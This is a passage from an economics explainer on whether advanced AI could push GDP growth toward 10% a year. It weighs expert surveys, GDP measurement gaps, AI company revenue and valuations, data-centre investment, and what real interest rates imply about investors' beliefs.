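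The experts may also be underestimating how quickly AI is improving. When the institute opened the survey on 20 April 2026, the best AI system by METR's measure could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted that this task length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose only slightly, from 7.9 to 8.1 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

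A high rating on that scale implies little about growth. Agriculture changed human life more than almost any other invention, but it did so over thousands of years, during which output per person barely grew.

In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about growth again, this time in all advanced economies. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, more than twice the recent rate, and saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. For poorer countries the median was about 6%, close to their growth in the 2000s. Some panellists thought that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

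Karger's team found a median of 4% for economists and AI experts together. Economists made up 57% of the experts in that survey, but only 23% of those on the panel in February, when its median for the United States was already 5%. So the 5% doesn't mean that experts have become more optimistic since the earlier survey.

Other surveys of economists are less specific. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has asked leading American economists whether AI will substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger's team, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

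### Two beliefs that multiply each other

Company leaders therefore disagree with most economists on both questions. They expect AGI about twenty years sooner, and some expect it to raise growth several times as much. The table combines these beliefs, using the economists' forecasts for 2045 to 2049. The right-hand column replaces their 3.5% for the rapid scenario with 10%, the low end of the range Amodei considers possible. Each figure is the average growth rate across the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities.

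| | Rapid progress brings 3.5% growth | Rapid progress brings 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress has a 14% chance | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| Rapid progress is certain | 3.5% | 10% |

An economist who becomes certain of rapid progress, but doesn't change her mind about its effects, raises her forecast from 2.6% to 3.5%. She gets the same increase if she accepts Amodei's view of the effects but still gives rapid progress a 14% chance. Her forecast reaches 10% only if she changes both beliefs.

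This explains how Cunningham could disagree with Karger's team about the cause of the dispute. If someone already believes that very capable AI would bring 10% growth, their forecast depends almost entirely on whether they expect that AI to arrive. A typical economist in the survey expects its arrival to add about one percentage point to growth. Cunningham is probably right about why the published models differ so much, and Karger's team is probably right about why economists differ from one another. Neither disagreement, about whether such AI will arrive or about how much growth it would bring, is large enough to explain the gap between economists and company leaders by itself.

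The averages in the table also differ from the median forecast the survey asked each person to give. An economist who gives a boom a 14% chance can leave it almost entirely out of her median forecast, however large she thinks it would be. She can therefore forecast 2.5% and still believe that AGI would transform the economy. The forecasts for the rapid scenario are much better evidence that most economists in the survey don't believe this.

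## What GDP counts and what it misses

GDP leaves out most of what people get for free, so AGI could change daily life enormously while GDP kept growing at its usual 2% a year. If everyone had a free AI doctor and a free AI tutor, people might live longer and learn more, but little of that benefit would appear in GDP.

### Free services and cheaper experts

Suppose a woman would pay up to $120 a month for a chatbot but gets it for $20. She receives $100 of value that she doesn't pay for, which economists call consumer surplus. GDP includes only the $20, or almost nothing if she uses a free version. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, cites bank data showing that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

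A chatbot can even lower GDP. If a tenant asks a free chatbot to check a lease instead of paying a lawyer $400, spending on legal services falls by $400, even if the advice is just as good. But the tenant can spend the $400 on something else, and the lawyer has time for other work. Once the lawyer finds that work, GDP returns to roughly its old level, although the tenant now has the lease advice as well as whatever the $400 bought.

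### How price indexes handle better products

To calculate real growth, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If people spend as much on translation as last year and the price per page has halved, output has doubled. This works only if statisticians can follow the price of the same product over time. A new product has no earlier price to compare. When an existing product improves, they have to estimate how much of any price change reflects the change in quality.

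The output of services is especially difficult to measure. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that statisticians often infer it from revenue. If an accounting firm uses AI to do the same work at half the price, and the price index doesn't capture the cut, the firm's output appears to halve.

New price data can change the economy's estimated growth rate. In November 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. Part of the increase came from software investment, mainly because of revised software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending represents more software.

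*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) calculates how large the adjustment for AI could be. It estimates that US spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. The price per token (a fragment of a word) of the cheapest model at each level of performance fell by 97% a year, but answers became about 2.2 times as long, so the price of an answer of a given quality fell by about 94%. After a similar adjustment for the computing used to train models, the paper finds that AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. Official statisticians seldom record quality-adjusted price falls of even 20% to 30% a year.

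If all this output had gone straight to consumers, and statisticians had accepted these prices, US growth in 2025 would have been roughly 3 percentage points higher. But much of AI's output goes to firms, which use it to make something else. If a law firm spends $100 on AI and sells a contract to a household for $1,000, GDP includes the $1,000 and doesn't count the $100 again. Better AI then raises GDP only if the firm produces more or better contracts. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that nobody knows how closely performance on AI tests matches economic value.

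### What chatbots are worth to their users

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson have tried to measure that value directly by asking users whether they would give up generative AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), they estimated that Americans received $97 billion of consumer surplus from the tools in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the companies. According to slides by Collis, 56% of users preferred to keep the tools when offered $1, and 12% still did at $400. The average value was $98 a month, which was multiplied by 82.3 million users and twelve months to get the total.

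The estimate has since nearly doubled. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts the annual surplus at $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. Nguyen's web page of the same name, which updates the paper, gives $183 billion for July 2026. The increase after March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

In these surveys, each person received a single random offer between $1 and $500. The average value in March was $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the total. The estimate may be too low because 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation ignores any value above that. It may be too high because the choices were hypothetical, and people might accept less if the money were real.

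Some of the $183 billion may already be in GDP, because nearly half the people surveyed in March used AI for work. If a free chatbot helps an employee produce more for her firm to sell, GDP includes the extra sales.

Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, points out that every good yields consumer surplus, so the same method could apply to everything people buy. Tap water is worth far more to a household than its water bill, and adding AI's surplus to GDP while leaving out water's would be misleading. For growth, the useful figure is the increase in surplus. AI's surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2% of US GDP, so counting it would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points.

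This is a small fraction of the 3 points implied by Korinek and McKelvey's prices. The two figures measure different things, but the difference suggests that AI output has grown much faster than its value to consumers. People probably ask their most useful questions first, so when they can ask sixteen times as many for the same money, the additional questions are worth less to them.

### The productivity J-curve

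Official figures can also understate firms' output while they reorganise around a new technology. A firm whose 100 workers each produce $100,000 of output a year produces $10 million in total. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI, sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have produced something valuable, a better way of working, but national accounts mostly treat the redesign as a running cost, whereas they would treat a new machine as investment.

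The next year all 100 workers return to their usual jobs, and the new system lets them produce $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 22%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than before the reorganisation. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* after the shape of its graph, which dips and then climbs. If AI eventually produces a boom in measured productivity, part of it may be the delayed return on reorganisation that firms are paying for now.

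"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that counting the hidden investment that went with research, software and computers would put total factor productivity (TFP) 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The adjusted level rose by about 4% relative to the official one over those 13 years, so official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. The effect of AI was then "small but growing".

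Uncounted investment could not easily hide a boom for long, because it adds to true growth only while it is increasing. To hide 3 percentage points of growth a year for five years, firms would have to raise their uncounted investment by about 15% of GDP, roughly what American firms now spend on all the buildings, equipment and software that GDP counts.

### How data centres enter GDP

While the benefits of using AI are partly hidden, the spending on data centres is easy to see. It enters GDP through the standard formula:

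GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a data centre in the United States for $100 million. ColoradoBiz reports that roughly three-quarters of the cost is computer equipment. If the company imports all of that equipment, investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $75 million, and GDP rises by $25 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes equipment made abroad.

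Some of the most striking claims about the boom do not subtract imports. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in data centres and information technology accounted for almost all US growth in early 2025. Estimates that subtract imports are lower and vary widely from quarter to quarter. The figures from Soto and colleagues in the table come from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), and those for the third quarter of 2026 come from Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Quarterly contributions are at annual rates.

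| Period | Contribution before subtracting imports | Contribution after subtracting imports | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 92% of growth | – | Furman |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points | Soto and colleagues |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points | Soto and colleagues |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth | Knightley |
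| Third quarter of 2026 | About as large as the imports | Close to zero | Econbrowser |

These estimates don't cover exactly the same spending. There is no official category for AI, so economists add up spending on computers, software and sometimes buildings and power plants. The totals therefore include ordinary office computers and other things unrelated to AI. The third-quarter comparison leaves out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic work. Knightley concludes that AI investment accounts for about a third of US growth in 2026.

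Without AI, growth would not necessarily have been a third lower, because data centres compete with other projects for builders, electricity and finance. Knightley notes that other business investment shrank year on year for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and some of those other projects might have gone ahead without the boom. On the other hand, rising technology shares have made richer households wealthier and more willing to spend. Knightley estimates that this adds about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP, but he attributes the whole increase in households' financial wealth since ChatGPT's release to AI.

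Data centre construction adds to GDP growth only while spending on it rises. If companies spend $600 billion on data centres one year and $600 billion the next, the second year's spending keeps GDP high but adds nothing to growth, and if they then cut back, growth falls. By contrast, an insurer that uses AI to process twice as many claims with the same staff can keep doing so after construction stops. Soto and colleagues judged in July 2026 that the US economy was still in the building phase. Strong growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence for the company leaders' forecasts, which depend mainly on what AI will do once it is in use.

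### How much growth could GDP miss?

Korinek and McKelvey argue that conventional GDP could miss much of a very fast technical change. National accounts were designed for an economy organised around people, and most AI output goes into making the final products that people buy, so it isn't shown separately. They propose a separate measure, "AI GDP", which treats AI systems much like a country that buys electricity and computing from the human economy, sells answers to it, and invests in better models. They estimate that AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in each of 2024 and 2025.

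Many people in the AI industry feel that ordinary statistics are missing something. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that people working on AI find it impossible to reconcile what the technology can do with the economy staying normal. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) say in *Making AI Count* that official statistics poorly reflect the ways AI changes business processes and the quality of services.

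But a huge increase in what AI systems produce doesn't by itself make people richer. If a million AI agents exchange messages and nobody gets a better product from it, GDP shouldn't rise. Korinek and McKelvey partly accept this. They say slow adoption is almost certainly part of why AI is hard to find in the statistics, and that if AI becomes useful across the whole economy, its growth may raise ordinary GDP more directly.

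Estimates suggest that the hidden gains are modest so far. Consumer surplus from chatbots adds perhaps 0.2 percentage points a year, and uncounted reorganisation might add another 0.3 if AI resembles earlier computing. The total of half a point is as much as Cowen expects AI to add to annual growth altogether, so it matters when comparing the low forecasts with one another, but it closes little of the gap between 2.5% and 10% growth.

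The part that GDP misses could become larger if AGI mainly provides free advice, teaching and entertainment. If the surplus from AI kept growing by 58% a year, as it did in the year to July 2026, it would reach about $1.8 trillion in 2031, and that year's increase would equal about 2% of today's GDP. The average American aged 18 to 64 would then have to value AI at more than $700 a month. That is possible for an AI that replaces a doctor and a tutor, but it is about six times the value that the average user reported in March 2026.

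With free benefits on that scale, Hassabis could be right about when AGI will arrive, and people could be much better off for it, while economists could still be right that GDP will grow slowly. But Amodei's growth figures are claims about GDP itself, so benefits that GDP doesn't count could not make them correct.

Growth of 10% a year doubles output in about seven years. The extra output would have to include many things that statisticians already count reasonably well, such as houses, cars, meals and flights. They might misjudge the quality of a new car or miss the value of free medical advice, but they would notice if factories made twice as many cars and builders finished twice as many homes.

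## What output, revenue and interest rates show so far

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about twice as fast as in the second. If AI use caused the acceleration, company leaders could cite national statistics to support their forecasts. Revenue, share prices and interest rates might give earlier evidence, because investors have to guess at growth before statisticians can measure it.

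### Output, productivity and jobs

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose by 3.7% while hours worked rose by 0.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures before another agency raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, so the bureau will probably revise its productivity growth figure upwards too.

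Productivity figures are more erratic by quarter than over longer periods. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised official figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth has, if anything, slowed while AI models improved a great deal. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That difference of 0.7 percentage points is about what Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but ChatGPT appeared only three years into the period.

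Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to growth in 2026. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics attributed the strong third quarter partly to a "rampant AI boom" (RTTNews, *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3*, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimated that AI spending added 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026 as measured, or 0.3 points on what it calls a "true" basis (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Both are mainly judging the effect of building data centres, not of using AI.

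Economists can estimate the effect of using AI from the time it saves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 estimate of a rise of about 0.1% to 0.9% in output per hour. It was calculated by multiplying the share of working hours in which people used AI by the extra work they got done in those hours. This assumes that workers spend all the time they save on equally valuable work. The gain is smaller if they take longer breaks or wait for a colleague who works at the old pace.

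Korinek and colleagues' formula gives a second estimate, based on tasks. In mid-2026, people used AI for 1.4% of work tasks. If it makes them 35% more productive at those tasks, as in the modest scenario, TFP rises by about 0.25%. This method converts the time saved into output by treating it as a saving in labour costs.

Both estimates are totals since generative AI appeared, so the yearly effect is smaller. Productivity is now nearly 5% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate. Even the higher estimate would account for less than a fifth of that gap.

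The output figures fit both views, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios barely differ before 2028 and Acemoglu's estimate allows for a small gain by now. Several more years of 3.6% growth would count against the lowest forecasts but would not show that AI can raise growth to 10%. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, notes that productivity grew an average of 3.6% a year in the boom that began in the mid-1990s. That boom lasted about eight years, and then growth returned to its earlier rate.

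Evidence about jobs is also disputed. The August 2026 update of Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI for work they used to give to beginners. However, many of these jobs are in software, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots had little effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The Stanford result is consistent with the early stage of the job losses Amodei predicts, but also with AI changing only a few occupations. Unemployment among all office workers would be better evidence, since Korinek and colleagues expect it to approach 18% by 2030 in the extreme scenario.

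### What customers pay for AI

Axios reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in late September 2026, and Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both figures are run rates, which scale revenue from a short period, often a month, up to a full year. They are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. Together they come to about $135 billion, equal to 0.4% of US GDP, although some of the revenue comes from customers abroad.

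The two companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in about nine months, from roughly $30 billion at the start of the year to $135 billion in September 2026. At that pace it would exceed US GDP in 2029, so growth has to slow. The table shows what slower growth from the September level would lead to. The shares are of today's US GDP, about $32 trillion.

| Yearly growth in revenue | September 2028 | September 2030 |
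|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300 billion (0.9%) | $680 billion (2.1%) |
| 100% | $540 billion (1.7%) | $2.2 trillion (6.8%) |
| 200% | $1.2 trillion (3.8%) | $10.9 trillion (34%) |

If revenue doubled every year, the two companies would pass $1 trillion in 2029, which roughly fits Amodei's expectation that the industry will earn trillions before 2030. Even if revenue reached $2.2 trillion and all of the increase were extra US output, it would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, the top of the range that most economists forecast.

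Revenue can understate what AI is worth, because many customers would pay more than they do and other people use free versions. But if AI were already raising US output by 10%, customers would be getting about $24 of extra output for every dollar they spend. The estimates based on time savings suggest a far smaller return.

Revenue can also overstate the value created. If a company cancels a $1 million contract with a call centre and spends the money on AI that does the same work, AI revenue rises by $1 million, but the company's customers get nothing new. Output rises later, if the call-centre workers find other jobs. Some companies also pay for AI they try and abandon. Adding up AI companies' revenue counts some of it twice, because a start-up that sells a coding assistant may pay Anthropic much of its income for the model it uses.

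Revenue so far fits both views, but it could soon rule out the lowest forecasts. Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.66% is worth about $210 billion a year at today's GDP. He based it on experiments that measured the time workers saved, and he did not subtract the price of the tool. So if AI saved American firms only that much, they would not keep paying more than about $210 billion a year for it. Two more years of doubling would bring the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to $540 billion a year. Acemoglu's estimate would then be too low, unless most of that revenue came from consumers or from abroad.

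### What investors assume about profits

In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters. Its valuation in March was $852 billion. The September figure is about 20 times its yearly revenue.

As a rough estimate, suppose investors want a return of 10% a year and receive no dividends before 2030. To justify this price, OpenAI must then be worth about $2 trillion in 2030 ($1.4 trillion × 1.1⁴). If investors in 2030 pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, OpenAI needs a profit of about $82 billion. At a profit margin of 25%, that takes revenue of about $330 billion, nearly five times the current rate. If investors want 15% a year because the risk is high, the required revenue is about $390 billion. It would be higher if OpenAI sold many new shares to pay for data centres.

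Revenue of $330 billion is about 1% of US GDP, so the valuation doesn't require explosive growth. If Cowen is right that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth, US output will be about 2% higher after four years, or $650 billion a year. One successful company could plausibly earn half that, especially with customers around the world. Acemoglu's estimate implies a much smaller gain in output, which would make that revenue less plausible.

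We also can't tell from the valuation whether investors are betting on a likely moderate success or an unlikely enormous one. Investors who cared only about the average outcome would pay the same for a company certain to be worth $2 trillion in 2030 as for one with a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer expected growth from what technology companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' own guidance and analysts' estimates put the total at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate nearly $1.1 trillion for 2027. They assume that the companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants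 is proportional to how productive that equipment is:

equipment wanted after a boom ÷ equipment wanted before = productivity after ÷ productivity before

If the chance of further booms stays the same, the planned spending implies that AI companies expect their productivity to rise about 2.7-fold.

Without another boom, this one adds 5 percentage points to US output by 2030. But Wachter and Wachter also allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. In the most extreme case, AI adds 58 points. Spread over four years, these gains range from about 1.2 to 12 percentage points a year, which covers both Goldman Sachs's forecast and the growth Amodei considers possible.

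The method assumes that managers are right, or at least that they believe what their spending implies. A company may build data centres because it fears losing customers to a rival, even if it expects the industry to overbuild. Telecommunications investment reached about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, before many of the companies failed. AI investment is about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026. Still, the spending shows that these companies expect much more from AI than Acemoglu does.

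### The interest-rate test

Faster growth doesn't always make shares more valuable, because it can raise interest rates as well as profits. A profit of $1,000 in ten years is worth about $820 today at an interest rate of 2%, but only about $350 at 11%. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore look for evidence of investors' beliefs about AI in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation.

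Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either very fast growth or extinction. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and expects AI to raise her income to $500,000 in ten years. She has little reason to save now and might prefer to borrow. If most people thought like her, borrowers would outnumber lenders, and rates would rise until enough people agreed to lend. People who expected AI to kill everyone would have no reason to save for old age, so their lower saving would also push rates up.

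The standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + growth of consumption per person ÷ σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to let their spending vary over time. Economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2. Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and assume the first two terms add up to 1%. Growth of 1% per person then gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to the rate in rich countries at the time, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Growth of 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, would give 11%.

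They also present evidence from many countries that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. But no rich country has had growth near 10% while investors could buy inflation-protected bonds, so nobody has tested the formula under those conditions.

Investors can see long-term real rates directly, because the US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation. On 23 November 2026 these bonds yielded 2.78% over ten years and 3.19% over thirty, according to a German market report, *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that an auction four days earlier produced the highest ten-year real yield at any such auction since 2002. The thirty-year yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021, but Richter attributes that low partly to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases (*30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, 2026).

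In Chow and colleagues' formula, a real rate of 3.19% corresponds to per-person growth of about 2.2% a year for thirty years, which is healthy but ordinary and far below 10%. Ten-year real yields were higher in January 2000, at 4.41%, and Klein argues from the 1990s that a sustained productivity boom would mean higher real rates than today's.

Real interest rates were lower when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong.

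Real rates have risen since, and a modest chance of a boom would raise them only slightly. Suppose investors think that consumption per person might grow by 1% a year for five years and then by 10% a year for the next five, and that otherwise it will grow by 1% throughout. Applying the same assumptions to a ten-year bond gives these yields:

| Chance that investors give the boom | Ten-year real yield |
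|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 6.4% |

If nothing else had changed, the yield of 2.78% would imply that investors give the boom a surprisingly high chance of about one in five, but a good deal else has changed.

### Why real rates have risen

Government borrowing is one reason real interest rates have risen. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes most of the rise in bond yields between February and early September 2026 to higher real yields, which it explains by large deficits, $40 trillion of government debt, and a shift from central banks to private investors who demand higher returns. Companies also issued 27% more debt in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, partly to build data centres. That borrowing raises real rates even if the companies are wrong about AI. By November, investors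 were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate in December.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate these causes. They estimated that the real rate investors expect in normal conditions had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, then added up that rate's movements in the three days around each important piece of news. News about government budgets explained about 20% of the rise. The rate fell around AI news, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about monetary policy didn't explain the rise either, which they call a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, before the further rise in 2026.

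A fall in real rates after AI news is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also found such a fall when they studied 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Some long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

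In the simplest model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It seems odd that better AI would make investors expect less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save most of their income and buy safe bonds. Or investors may expect faster growth to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. According to their summary of *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. None of these explanations clearly accounts for both the falls and the rises.

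Investors could also expect very fast growth while real rates stay ordinary, because uncertainty may hold rates down. People save more when they don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work, and the extra saving lowers real rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe real rate rises by only about half a percentage point because investors are so unsure whether the boom will continue.

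Chow and colleagues accept two other exceptions. If AI creates products people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may save for them even though they expect to be richer. People who care mainly about being better off than their neighbours would have little reason to save less if everyone's income rose together.

Perhaps few investors have seriously considered fast growth from AI. The US government has about $32 trillion of tradable debt, and a few thousand people who expect AGI by 2029 can't move a market that large. A hedge fund that shares their view can bet on higher real rates, but it might lose money for years before the bet paid off. A bet on extinction would never pay. Professional investors also disagree about how AI affects rates. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) interprets high long-term yields as a sign that markets expect AI to raise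 productivity, whereas PIMCO thinks AI may lower real rates for several years.

Of these indicators, real interest rates come closest to separating the two views, because sustained growth of 10% would normally mean rates several times as high. Current rates suggest that investors as a group do not confidently expect such growth, though it would be hard to tell from rates if they gave it a less-than-even chance or were very uncertain about it. Bond investors have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive, so low rates are better evidence of what investors believe than of what AI will do.
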